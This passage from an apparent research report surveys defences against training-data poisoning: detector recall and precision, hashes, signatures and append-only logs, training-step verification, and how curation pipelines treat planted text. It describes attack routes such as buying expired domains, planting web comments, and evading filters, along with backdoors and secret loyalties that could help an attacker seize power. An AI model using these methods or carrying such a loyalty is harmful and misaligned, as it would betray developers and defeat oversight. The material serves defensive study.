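One confirmed hit may be enough to raise an alarm, since a developer who has found one poisoned document can search for others with the same wording or origin. If the detector catches each of *k* poisoned documents independently with probability *r* (its recall), it catches at least one with probability 1 − (1 − *r*)^*k*. With 250 poisoned documents, a recall of only 1.2% gives a 95% chance of catching at least one. A developer who only needs an alarm can therefore set a very strict threshold, giving up most of the detector's recall to avoid false alarms.

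In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, a language model rated training samples from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were. With 12.5% of the data poisoned, 5 of the 7 samples with the top rating were poisoned. At 6.25% it was 3 of 5, and at 3.125% it was 1 of 3. These counts are tiny, but they are close to the 54% and 36% that the precision formula predicts for the two lower fractions if the rater's error rates stayed the same. Even at the lowest fraction, someone checking only the three top-rated samples would have found poison. With the same error rates and 250 poisoned documents in a billion, only about one top-rated sample in 230,000 would be poisoned.

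To stop the attack, a defender has to remove enough poison that the backdoor does not form. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) poses the problem as whether a defender can find "enough" poison to make an attack inert. In the running example, a precision of 0.002% rules out human review, but software can still delete every flagged document. This would remove 1% of the clean data and leave 25 poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues found that even 100 were too few for a reliable backdoor of the kind they tested, so this attack would probably fail.

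Deletion can reduce the diversity of the data as well as its volume, because false positives can remove legitimate but unusual examples, according to the Alan Turing Institute's reference page *Data Poisoning Detection*.

An attacker can respond by planting more. Of *k* planted documents, *k*(1 − *r*) survive on average, so an attack that needs *n* survivors requires

*k* = *n* / (1 − *r*).

If *n* is 250, the attacker needs 2,500 documents when recall is 90% and 25,000 when it is 99%. Ordinary losses on the way to the training set raise these numbers further. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) separates the chance of getting text onto a web page from the chance that the text survives crawling, extraction and curation. If a fraction *s* survives those steps, the attacker needs *n* / [*s*(1 − *r*)] documents.

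The formula assumes that the detector misses a fixed share of every attack. But poisoned documents from one attacker often resemble each other, so a detector that misses one may miss the rest for the same reason. An average recall of 90% could mean that it catches every document from nine attackers and none from the tenth, who then needs only *n* documents. In *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), for example, one set of poisoned product reviews survived a series of routine curation filters slightly less often than matching clean reviews. The whole difference came from one filter that published curation pipelines leave out, and under those pipelines the poisoned and clean reviews survived equally often.

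A filter with high recall can also leave enough poison for the attack to work. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter for captioned images that compares each example with similar images and texts, and looks for phrases that recur suspiciously. Across 19 attack set-ups, the filter removed an average of 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean data. In one set-up it removed 91% of the poison, yet the attack worked as well as before. When the researchers removed only the poison that the filter had found, the attack still succeeded 79% of the time, compared with 1.6% when they removed all the poison.

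Removing every poisoned document is far harder. A detector with 90% recall has a 0.9^250 chance of catching all 250, or about 4 in a trillion. To have a 95% chance, it would need 99.98% recall. A developer would need to aim this high only if very few samples were enough for an attack, or if nobody knew how many an attack required.

### Why rates from heavily poisoned data do not carry over

Poison is 200,000 times rarer in the example's web corpus than in a test with 5% poison, so precision falls even if the detector behaves the same way on both. In *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, Improta (2025) ran a scanner for security flaws over 1,200 programming examples, some of which contained planted vulnerable code. As the poison fraction rose from 5% to 20%, recall barely changed, from 58% to 62%, but precision rose from 30% to 80%. Most of the rise in precision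 follows from the formula, since precision would still have reached 69% if the false positive rate had stayed at its initial 7%.

The detector's error rates can also change when poison is rare. Some methods look for a group of samples that resemble each other and differ from the rest, and a very small group may not stand out. In *Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks* (2023), the recall of two such detectors fell almost to zero when 0.5% of the data was poisoned. Li and colleagues' filter missed the poison at all four fractions they tried below 5%. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) covers detectors that examine finished models. It attributes its low detection rates to a deliberately low poison fraction and notes that the detectors' original papers used much higher ones.

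Other methods look for isolated outliers. They can fail when there is more poison, because poisoned samples then have each other as neighbours. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) calls more than 5% poison in web-scale data highly unlikely, but at 10%, one of its detectors had an AUROC of 0.0, meaning that every poisoned sample scored below every clean one. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) found a similar drop in systems that retrieve passages to answer questions. Two detectors had an AUROC of 0.999 when one of the retrieved passages was poisoned and 0.46 when five were. Detectors of this kind might fail even when the poison fraction is low, since 250 near-identical documents could still be each other's nearest neighbours in a corpus of a billion.

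False positive rates also depend on the data. Li and colleagues' filter removed 5 to 10% of the data in clean collections drawn from a single source, but 20% of the data in a clean collection that mixed sources, as web corpora do.

### Attackers who adapt

A published recall is usually an average over attacks that already existed when the researchers built the detector. A real attacker can read the paper and choose the attack that the detector handles worst. In a review by Abad and colleagues, researchers had considered an attacker who adapts in this way for about 58% of the defences.

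Evading a detector can weaken the attack. When Li and colleagues simulated attackers who knew exactly how their filter worked, one version of the attack cut the filter's recall to 1%, but the attack's success rate without any filter also fell, from 87% to 8%. This fits their argument that poison must leave some collective trace in the data to influence the model. Another version was more worrying because it cut recall to 13% and raised the attack's success rate after filtering from 1.6% to 16%. By the formula for planted documents, an attacker facing 98.4% recall must plant about 60 times as many samples as they would without a filter, while at 13% recall they need only 15% more.

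However, the attacker has to adapt before the developer collects the data. Someone who planted text in 2024 could not have tested it against a detector built in 2026. A developer who has kept the data can also scan it again whenever a better detector appears.

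## Records of where data came from and what was trained on

A provenance record lists the origin of a piece of data and every later change to it. Developers can use it to check whether a document is still the one they first recorded, which is simpler than judging whether it looks poisoned, as a detector must. Strange but harmless text passes this check, but so does text that was already poisoned when it was first recorded.

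### Hashes, signatures, lineage records and logs

A file's cryptographic fingerprint is called a hash. The most common hash function, SHA-256, produces 256 bits for a file of any size, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing even one letter gives an unrelated one. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same SHA-256 hash, so comparing a file's hash with the one recorded earlier exposes any later change. But an intruder who can edit both the file and the list of hashes can hide a change by updating the recorded hash to match.

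Developers can also combine the hashes of a whole dataset into one. They hash each document, then hash the results in pairs, and repeat until a single hash is left. With this structure, called a Merkle tree, they can confirm that a document belongs to a dataset of a billion documents using about 30 hashes.

A digital signature ties a hash to a person or organisation. The signer computes it with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify it. Signatures expose changes by people who lack the secret key, including an intruder who replaced both the file and its hash. The NSA recommends signing the original data and having whoever makes a later change sign the new version. A signature does not expose a malicious change by someone with a valid key, but it identifies which key they used.

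Training data rarely reaches the model in the form the crawler saved. A lineage record lists, for each transformation, the hash of the input, the program and its version, the settings, and the hash of the output. If the program is deterministic, an auditor can rerun the step and compare output hashes. This exposes any text that the recorded program could not have produced.

An append-only log protects the records themselves. Each new entry eᵢ is hashed together with the value stored before it:

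Lᵢ = H(Lᵢ₋₁ ∘ eᵢ),

where H is the hash function and ∘ means joining two strings. Changing or deleting an old entry changes every later value. Someone who controls the whole log could recompute them all, so the developer has to send the latest value regularly to an outsider, such as an auditor. NSA wants developers to verify the database's certificate whenever a training run opens it. If the check fails, they should abort the run and audit the database.

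### A document altered between collection and training

Suppose a crawler saves a web page about a programming library on 3 March. On 5 March, an extraction program turns the page into plain text. On 20 April, someone with access to the storage system edits the text, adding a sentence that recommends an insecure setting. Training starts on 1 May.

Without records, the training program reads the altered text and nothing fails. If the developer recorded a hash on 5 March, the program computes a different one on 1 May and can stop. An intruder who wants to avoid this has to change more than the text:

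- If the intruder also replaces the hash in the dataset's list, the text and the hash agree, but the signature on the list no longer verifies.
- If the intruder is an employee who can sign the new list, the signature verifies. However, an auditor who reruns the extraction program on the saved web page gets the text without the extra sentence.
- If the employee also edits the saved page and rewrites the March entries, the rerun reproduces the altered text, but the later values in the log no longer follow from the earlier ones. Recomputing those values does not help, because they then differ from the ones the outside auditor already holds.

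If the page's own author wrote the sentence before 3 March, every check passes.

### Web content that changes after indexing

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed how vulnerable datasets were without hashes. They studied ten collections of images with captions or labels. Maintainers often can't distribute the images because of storage costs, privacy and copyright, so they publish a list of web addresses, and each user downloads the images separately. By then some of the domains have expired, and anyone can buy them and serve different images from the old addresses. The researchers called this split-view poisoning.

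In 2023, an attacker could have spent $60 on expired domains and controlled at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two widely used datasets, for a year. For LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images. In a simulated attack, replacing only 1,000 of them made a model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, so on the day it was released, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains, which cost less than $1,000 in total.

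Carlini and colleagues checked whether people still downloaded these datasets by buying six expired domains for each one and logging the requests, without serving any images. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They found no evidence that anyone had carried out the attack. In one dataset of 3.3 million images, the only suspicious domain belonged to a reseller showing advertisements.

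The remedy is for the maintainer to publish a hash of each image and for the user's download program to discard any image that doesn't match. Before the study, only two of the ten datasets had hashes, and most of the popular download programs for those two ignored them. After hearing from the researchers, the maintainers of six datasets published SHA-256 hashes of their images. The researchers also added optional hash checking to img2dataset, which made about three-quarters of the requests they had logged. But three large datasets released after the first version of the study came without hashes.

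Hash checks discard a lot of good data. Of the 3.3 million images indexed in 2018 for Conceptual Captions 3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes. Websites routinely resize and recompress images, which changes their hashes. The check catches every image swapped after indexing, but if none of the changed images was poisoned, its false positive rate is about 62%. A perceptual hash, which tolerates small changes, would keep more of the data, but Carlini and colleagues reject it as a defence because attackers can design poisoned images that pass.

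Hashes also depend on an honest maintainer, because a dishonest one could give different users different indexes. The researchers suggest a public log, like the one that records website certificates, so that users can confirm they all received the same index.

A hash can't reveal poison that was already in the data when the maintainer first recorded it. Wikipedia publishes snapshots of its articles on a known schedule, and a malicious edit made just before a snapshot stays in it even if a moderator reverts the edit minutes later. Users who checked the snapshot against its hash would only confirm that they had the vandalised version. Carlini and colleagues recommend delaying the snapshot's release so that it can include moderators' corrections. They estimate that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of reverted edits from 50% to 90%, leaving a fifth as much vandalism.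 Copying articles in random order over 24 hours would also help, because an attacker could no longer predict when a given article would be copied. Neither measure stops an edit that moderators don't recognise as malicious.

General web crawls have neither a trusted earlier version nor moderators. A developer can hash a crawled page on arrival, but the page may already contain poison, which may survive cleaning. Carlini and colleagues suggest trusting content only if it appears on many websites, so that an attacker would have to control many of them. This would also throw away anything that only one site publishes.

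### Finding a bad source by training without it

Records of origin can help find poison that was there from the start, because an attacker usually controls a few sources rather than all of them. Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, used this to test data one source at a time. Their procedure requires a small set of trusted data:

1. Group the untrusted data by source, such as the sensor or user account that supplied it.
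2. Train one model on all the untrusted data and another on everything except one group.
3. Compare the two models' accuracy on the trusted data.
4. If the model trained without the group is more accurate, remove the group permanently. Then test the next one.

An earlier method, Reject on Negative Impact (RONI), tests samples individually. Testing a whole group makes the effect of the poison easier to see and takes far fewer training runs.

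The experiments trained small classifiers on data from simulated devices, some of which sent only poisoned samples. In one experiment, two devices supplied 200 poisoned samples out of the 1,000 used for training, which lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points. The method needed at least 120 trusted samples to do better than no defence. With 280, its accuracy was close to that of a model trained only on clean data. In another experiment, on handwritten digits, 90 trusted samples were enough for a large improvement.

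The table shows average accuracy when each device supplied 70 samples. There were two categories, so guessing would give 50%.

| Devices compromised | Clean data only | No defence | Grouped by source | RONI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92.9% | 87.8% | 88.0% | 90.1% |
| 20% | 93.0% | 67.6% | 79.2% | 72.8% |
| 30% | 93.0% | 51.0% | 72.8% | 52.2% |
| 50% | 92.6% | 50.0% | 72.0% | 50.0% |
| 70% | 92.6% | 50.0% | 59.8% | 50.0% |

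Grouping helped most when the attack was severe. With 10% of devices compromised, it made almost no difference here, and with 50 samples per device it lowered accuracy from 85.8% to 83.4%. Removing a group by mistake also discards all its good samples. In a test with 100 samples per device, the method stopped helping once half the devices were compromised.

Baracaldo and colleagues also proposed a version for developers with no trusted data. It randomly splits every group into a training half and an evaluation half. To test a group, it removes that group from both halves, so that a malicious source cannot influence its own assessment. In a toy example, a simple model scored 82% with all the data included. Removing the poison from the training half alone lowered the score to 78%, because the poisoned samples left in the evaluation half now counted as errors, and the method would have kept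 the bad source. Removing it from both halves raised the score to 93%. The researchers did not test this version beyond the toy example, and they left attacks by several cooperating sources to future work.

The method is poorly suited to finding backdoors in language models. It needs a training run for every source, and a web crawl has too many sources for that. It also identifies sources that reduce accuracy, which backdoors usually don't do. Developers could group sources more coarsely and measure a specific behaviour instead of accuracy, but they would have to know which behaviour to measure.

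### Checking that the recorded data trained the model

A perfect record of a dataset does not prove that the training program used only that dataset. An insider could add undeclared batches or fine-tune the finished model on other data. An auditor could repeat the entire run, but this would double the compute, and even without tampering, the two runs may produce different weights because of small differences in hardware arithmetic.

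Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed a method that takes less compute. The trainer gives the auditor the data, code, settings and a series of checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). The auditor then checks three things.

1. **The starting point and data order.** A number called the seed determines both the initial weights and the order of the data. The trainer has to compute it from the data itself:

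   s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r),

   where d₁ to dₐ are the data points and r is a number the trainer chooses. Changing one bit of the data gives a completely different order. This prevents a trainer from finishing a model and then constructing an innocent dataset that would have led to the same weights.

2. **Memorisation.** For a data point d and weights W, the auditor computes

   M(d, W) = (average loss on held-out data) − (loss on d).

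M(d, Wᵢ) is high when the model at checkpoint Wᵢ predicts d better than similar text it has not trained on. The auditor then measures the jump between consecutive checkpoints, M(d, Wᵢ) − M(d, Wᵢ₋₁). If the transcript is genuine, the jump is usually largest at the first checkpoint after the model trained on d.

3. **Weight changes.** The auditor looks for unusually large changes between checkpoints, retrains the suspicious segments and compares the results with the trainer's weights.

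The main experiments used a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Testing 1% of the data exposed invented checkpoints, and a related test could detect when the trainer had skipped even a small part of the declared data.

Poisoning adds data, which is much harder to detect. The memorisation test cannot find undeclared documents, because the auditor doesn't have them and so cannot compute their loss. Choi and colleagues did detect large additions to a single segment (5% extra data from a different source, or 50% extra from the same one) by their effect on the weights. But they say that a modest addition to a few segments would escape detection, and that the method cannot yet find inserted backdoors. The method also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, where the data does not exist before training starts. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes the same gap and calls for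 ways to prove that a particular sample was not used.

Proof-of-Training-Steps, published in October 2025, was aimed directly at backdoors. Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025), in *Pots*, have the auditor check a single training step, meaning one update of the weights from one batch. The trainer reports the batch, the settings and the new weights. The auditor starts from the same old weights, freezes the early layers of the model and repeats the update on the last layer or layers only. The test statistic is the Euclidean distance between the auditor's and the trainer's versions of those layers:

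D = ‖W_auditor − W_trainer‖₂.

The auditor rejects the step if D exceeds a threshold based on the distances between honest repetitions. In fine-tuning experiments on four models, the distance rose noticeably once about 10% of a batch consisted of undeclared poisoned samples. The exception was Llama-3.2-1B, where the shift appeared at 50% when only the last layer was checked, though checking a few more layers made smaller amounts detectable. The test also detected up to three hidden poisoned steps before the declared one. The researchers report how far the weights diverged but not recall or false positive rates, which makes the method hard to compare with other detectors.

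Ten per cent is far more poison than a web-scale attack needs, and a thousand times the 0.01% that Carlini and colleagues could have bought for $60. In the 250-document study, the poison made up at most 0.0035% of the training data. If an insider added one of those documents to a batch of 491,520 tokens, the size Choi and colleagues used, it would still be only 0.34% of the batch. More importantly, poison from the web is normally part of the declared data, so the auditor repeats the step with the same poisoned batch, gets the same weights and accepts the step.

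*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, September 2026) describes a system that can detect much smaller undeclared changes. A small signing program records every training step in an append-only log. Each entry contains a hash of the batch and compact fingerprints of the model's state before and after the update, so a trainer cannot hide extra steps between two entries. The system also replays a random 1% of the steps in full on the trainer's own hardware, so an outsider only has to check the signed log.

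If *k* steps contain undeclared data and the system replays each step with probability 1%, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.99^*k*. This is 92% for 250 bad steps and over 99% for 500. For 10 bad steps it is only 10%, so poison concentrated in a few batches would probably escape. However, Souly and colleagues found that an attacker who concentrates the poison needs more of it. In their own tests, Liu and Sharma detected added, removed and substituted data with near certainty at the amounts that earlier studies had found effective for poisoning. When they tried to alter a finished model without changing its fingerprint, they could not avoid disturbing its ordinary behaviour.

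| Method | Added cost | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | 1.3% of training compute, plus any retraining | 1 billion parameters |
| Seddik and colleagues | at best about a third of a training step for each step checked | 1.5 billion parameters |
| Liu and Sharma | up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | 2 billion parameters |

All three models are small by current standards. Proof-of-Training-Steps also requires the auditor to have the same hardware as the trainer. The practical version of Liu and Sharma's system assumes that the trainer cannot tamper with the signing program, even though the program runs on the trainer's machines. Purely cryptographic proofs would avoid that assumption, but Liu and Sharma cite a time of just under a second per update for a model of only 10 million parameters.

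### Davidson's case for tracking all training data

In *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (Forethought, January 2026), a rough research note, Tom Davidson argues that AI companies should track all their training data in a tamper-proof way. He is concerned that an attacker could poison the training data of an advanced AI system to give it a secret loyalty, and that the system could later help the attacker seize power. Davidson thinks such attacks could become catastrophic once AI systems match human experts at AI research, because a system with a secret loyalty could then pass it on to its successors.

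Davidson compares companies with different levels of security. If a company only audits its finished models, which he suspects is all the leading companies do now, an attacker could replace a widely used model with a disloyal one. If the company prevents this, the attacker has to interfere with training. But if the company lacks a complete record of its training data, the attacker can still insert anything, including examples that tie the loyalty to an arbitrary password. The auditors then have to detect the loyalty by examining only the model, and he expects they will ultimately fail.

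A company that tracks all its training data can filter out poison before training and search the stored data again when it audits the model. The attacker therefore has to write poison that looks innocent both times. Davidson wants research on this now, partly because the tracking infrastructure may take a long time to build.

Later evidence supports the argument more strongly than Davidson expected. He thought black-box audits could probably catch a secret loyalty in the models of the time. Four months later, Lamerton and Roger's five audit techniques failed unless the auditor already knew who benefited, and reading the training data worked better. The loyalty they studied was narrow, so a broader one might still be easy to find.

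The most obvious objection is cost, though storage is a minor part of it. SHA-256 hashes for a billion documents take up 32 gigabytes, and the text used to train the largest model in the 250-document study would fit in about a terabyte. Covering every route by which data can reach a model, including small fine-tuning runs and user feedback, is more expensive. Verifying the training steps as well could make a 100-day run take up to 119 days. Keeping everything may also conflict with privacy or copyright obligations to delete data. A log can retain a deleted document's hash, but the hash can't be used to check the document's text for poison.

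Davidson answers that AI systems capable enough to make the attack catastrophic could also speed up the engineering, so he thinks companies will more likely than not have tracking in place by then. This is only partly reassuring, because his list of possible attackers includes a misaligned AI system, which might then be helping to build the log.

Tracking also cannot stop an insider with permission to add data from adding poisoned data in the normal way, but it leaves evidence of who did it, which may deter some people and will help an investigation. An insider who runs the log is more dangerous, so the company would have to divide the signing keys among several people and keep copies of the log elsewhere. Davidson also suggests restricting who knows how the data filter works, because an insider who knows can test poisoned data against it in advance.

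Data generated by models is a harder problem. Davidson worries that an attacker with access to a partly trained model could use it to create harmless-looking data that shifts the model's behaviour. He proposes admitting data generated midway through training only if the company has tracked and vetted its origin. A useful record would have to include the generating model's weights, instructions and sampling settings. Such a record would have exposed the problem in the number-list experiments by Clarke and colleagues, because it would have contained the instruction to answer only in German. But if the generating model's weights already contained the unwanted trait, nothing in the record would look unusual.

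### What official texts ask for

The joint guidance from May 2025 is not legally binding. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), the US cybersecurity agency's announcement, encourages defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review it. Besides recommending hashes, signatures and logs, the guidance advises organisations to consider requiring suppliers to formally certify that their datasets and models contain no known compromised data. It asks dataset maintainers to download their indexed content again periodically and review any changes. It advises organisations without the resources to vet web-crawled data not to use it until better safeguards exist. NSA and its partners acknowledge that they cannot yet prescribe precise methods for filtering malicious data at web scale.

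They also recommend adding clean data to outnumber a few poisoned examples, so that the model "forgets" them. The 250-document study, published five months later, is evidence against this advice, as are Clarke and colleagues' experiments.

NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies attacks but imposes no requirements. According to the OECD's catalogue of AI policies, it pairs each category of attack with possible defences and their limitations. *AI Under Fire*, the security company Venafi's summary of an earlier edition, lists cleaning the training data and verifying its provenance and integrity among the defences against poisoning.

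The EU's AI Act imposes legal duties on providers of high-risk AI systems, but these duties do not apply yet. Article 10 requires them to manage their training data properly, including how they collect it, where it comes from and how they label and clean it. Article 15 requires the systems to be secure, including, where appropriate, through measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and the manipulation of pre-trained components. Neither article prescribes hashes, signatures or logs.

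Both articles were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them less than two weeks before that date. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. General-purpose language models have separate rules, so Articles 10 and 15 matter mainly to companies that build such a model into a high-risk system.

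## What routine data cleaning removes

Developers clean web text before training on it to get a better model from less text, not to find poison. But cleaning discards most of what a crawler collects, so it could also remove a lot of poison.

### The steps of a curation pipeline

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, published its whole pipeline along with its open model Olmo 3. The pipeline started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, saved between 2013 and 2024. The table lists the steps in the order given in *Olmo 3* (2025). In the rows from web address to sentences, percentages are shares of the original documents, while those for duplicates are shares of what was left at that point.

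| Step | Property it examines | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| Text extraction | position in the page's layout | menus, scripts and other page furniture |
| Web address | words and sites on a blocklist of spam and adult content | 0.9% |
| Length | very short or very long text | 40.4% |
| Symbols | share of letters and digits | 22.1% |
| Repetition | text repeated within the document | 12.5% |
| Lines | too many digits, or stock phrases such as "read more" | 2.8% |
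| Language | estimated probability that the text is English | 2.4% |
| Sentences | number of sentences and use of capitals | 3.7% |
| Exact duplicates | identical text elsewhere | 67% |
| Near duplicates | largely the same text elsewhere | 23% |
| Repeated passages | long passages that occur elsewhere | 14% of the text |
| Quality classifier | resemblance to chosen examples | lowest 40% in each topic |

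Developers run the cleaning steps in different orders. *CuraWeb* (2026) describes a pipeline that checks the language first, then removes exact duplicates by comparing SHA-256 hashes, which cuts 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion. It applies the blocklist after that.

Finding near duplicates takes more work because there is no single hash to compare. Olmo 3's developers represented each document as the set of all runs of five consecutive tokens in it. The similarity of two documents with sets A and B is

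J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

the number of runs they share divided by the number that occur in either. Comparing every pair among 12.8 billion documents would take about 8 × 10^19 comparisons. A method called MinHash avoids this by giving each document 26 groups of 11 short codes, built so that any one code matches between two documents with probability J. The program compares two documents only if all 11 codes match in at least one group, which happens with probability

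1 − (1 − J^11)^26.

MinHash has a 90% chance of detecting a pair of documents with a similarity of 0.8, but only about a 1% chance at 0.5. The developers also split the collection into 32 parts and ran MinHash on each part separately, so near-copies in different parts could both remain.

The quality classifier is a small program trained with ordinary web text as negative examples and, as positive examples, conversations with AI assistants and answers from a forum where people explain things in simple terms. A page therefore scores well if its wording resembles a helpful answer, and a confident, well-written explanation can score well even if it is wrong. Olmo 3's developers repeated the highest-scoring 5% of pages up to seven times in the training data, so a poisoned page that scored well could be repeated too.

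None of these steps checks whether a document is true or harmless. The blocklist comes closest, but it filters by the site's address, not the text. Some pipelines also screen for offensive content. C4, an older public dataset, uses a list of banned words, and the Hindi collection in *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026) uses a language model to score each remaining document for toxicity and educational value. Neither method would catch a false claim written in polite language.

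Developers rely on such crude checks partly because of cost. Olmo 3's developers spent about $11,300 on computing for the filters that came before duplicate removal, or one dollar for every 22 million documents. No current method can check facts at that price, although a developer could afford to spend more per document on the small fraction that remains.

### Text planted in public comments

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, by Victoria Graf and colleagues, estimates how often text that a stranger posts as a comment on a web page would reach a training set. The estimate multiplies three probabilities, each of which assumes that the text got through the stage before:

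P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(text survives extraction) × P(page survives filtering).

The researchers searched 181,857 pages from a late-2025 crawl and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. They replaced the existing comments in saved copies of pages with short questions and answers, without posting anything on real sites, and ran the edited pages through Olmo 3's extraction and filtering tools. Extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments.

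Of the pages that still contained the planted text, 28.8% passed the rule-based checks. The language filter kept 40.4% of those, and the quality classifier kept 47.1% of what remained. Removing duplicates made no difference. Multiplying the three rates gives 5.5%, so the overall estimate is

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

Most of the loss had little to do with the poison. With their original comments, 7.2% of the pages survived filtering, and the researchers do not regard the difference from the poisoned versions as significant. The filters accept or reject whole pages, so whether a comment survives depends mainly on the page around it. For example, the language filter rejects a page in Spanish whatever its comments contain.

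Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Olmo 3's data, but the comparison is loose because the first figure is a share of crawled pages and the second is a share of cleaned ones. The 0.13% estimate may also be too high. In another count of 372,883 pages with comments, only 23% accepted comments without an account, and counting only such pages would lower the estimate to about 0.03%. Spam filters and moderators, which the simulation left out, would lower it further. The researchers tested only one pipeline, and commercial developers may crawl and filter differently.

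Advertisements did not work as a way to poison training data. An advertiser can pay to place text on thousands of sites, but the text almost never becomes part of the page a crawler saves. Common Crawl stores pages without running the scripts that load advertisements. Among more than a million advertising slots in the archive, 93% were empty placeholders and none held a text advertisement.

Some crawlers run scripts, so the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser. Most ad slots then filled, but 76% of them held a frame from another site, whose contents the browser keeps separate from the page's text. Another 5.6% contained readable text, but none of it came from an advertiser. It was either links that Google generates when it has no ad to show or stray pieces of code.

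### Rewriting by a language model

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in better prose. Graf and colleagues tested whether poison survives this rewriting. They inserted four kinds of poison into pages that had already passed every filter, then had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

Rewriting usually destroyed poison that depended on an exact string of characters. Random characters, meant to teach a model to answer with gibberish, survived in 1.2% of documents. Word-for-word repetition of a question, meant to teach a model to reveal its instructions, survived in 1.0%. In poison designed to make a model comply with harmful requests, the trigger survived in 6.7% of documents, but the harmful answers survived in 70%. Without the trigger, those answers are still bad training data but no longer create a backdoor.

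Poison that consisted of an ordinary claim survived much more often. Statements that one company's products were better than a competitor's remained in 65.3% of documents. A good rewriting model should keep such claims, because a paraphrase is supposed to preserve meaning. Rewriting also offers no protection if the developer trains on the original pages as well.

To measure how such claims affect a model, the same researchers trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data in which 0.1% of the tokens favoured one company over another, for example Boeing over Airbus. They compared the probabilities each model gave to paired statements with the company names swapped. The largest model favoured the chosen company 71.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After fine-tuning on clean data, the figures were 54.0% and 51.3%. Smaller models kept more of the bias. In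 the larger models, the effect of the poison that best survived rewriting had largely worn off by the end of post-training, though other kinds of claim might persist.

### Output of deployed poisoning tools

Some website owners who object to AI training already serve poisoned data to crawlers. *Anti-AI in the Wild*, by Yage Zhang and colleagues, describes data-poisoning services, which send crawlers normal-looking text and code with deliberate errors, and crawler traps, which generate an endless maze of pages, mainly to waste crawlers' time. The researchers collected 2,000 responses from a poisoning service called Poison Fountain and generated thousands of pages with two traps, Nepenthes and Iocaine. They ran all of this data through copies of four public pipelines.

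Three people read 322 samples of Poison Fountain's output to find out how much of it was wrong. They called a sample defective if it used a programming function that doesn't exist, misused a real one, stated a false fact or contained broken logic. By majority vote, 66.5% of the code samples and 69.6% of the text samples were defective.

Poison Fountain's code was run through the pipeline built for StarCoder2, an open model for programming, which removes near duplicates, machine-generated files, and files with very long lines or few letters and digits. The code passed 93.6% of the time, compared with 95.0% for unfiltered code from GitHub. As a poison detector, the pipeline therefore had a recall of 6.4% and a false positive rate of 5.0%, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Among the audited samples that passed, 65.2% were defective, so cleaning left the defect rate almost unchanged. Nearly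 all the code (99.7%) had valid syntax, and the pipeline does not test whether code does what it should. However, StarCoder2 draws on public code repositories rather than web crawls, so someone would first have to upload the code to one.

The other three pipelines clean web text for C4 and two newer public datasets, FineWeb and DCLM-baseline. The table shows how much of each kind of text remained after cleaning.

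| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM-baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes, imitating old books | 5.6% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Iocaine | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Unfiltered web pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

FineWeb removed a larger share of Poison Fountain's text than of ordinary English pages. Of the ordinary pages that passed the language check, 33% survived FineWeb and 47% survived C4. Poison Fountain's text seems to survive both filters better than ordinary pages when non-English pages are included, but that comparison is misleading because only 28% of the unfiltered pages were in English.

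One rule, which requires most words to contain a letter, accounted for 97% of the poisoned text that the pipelines removed, so the errors in the text were not the reason for its removal. Most of Poison Fountain's text imitates technical documentation, which is full of numbers and symbols, and the same rule removed real documentation even more often. Of the 27 audited text samples that passed FineWeb, 23 were defective.

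Learned classifiers did no better. When Zhang and colleagues ran DCLM-baseline's quality classifier alone, it accepted 43% of Poison Fountain's text but only 11% of ordinary English pages. It also accepted 90% of Iocaine's pages, which contain only titles, metadata and links. In the full pipeline, earlier steps removed all of those pages before they reached the classifier, so this mistake did no harm.

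In a further experiment, the researchers filled pages with meaningless generated text and varied only the formatting. Depending on the format, the survival rate under FineWeb's filters ranged from zero to over 90%. The filters evidently select documents by their form, so meaningless text can pass if it is formatted well.

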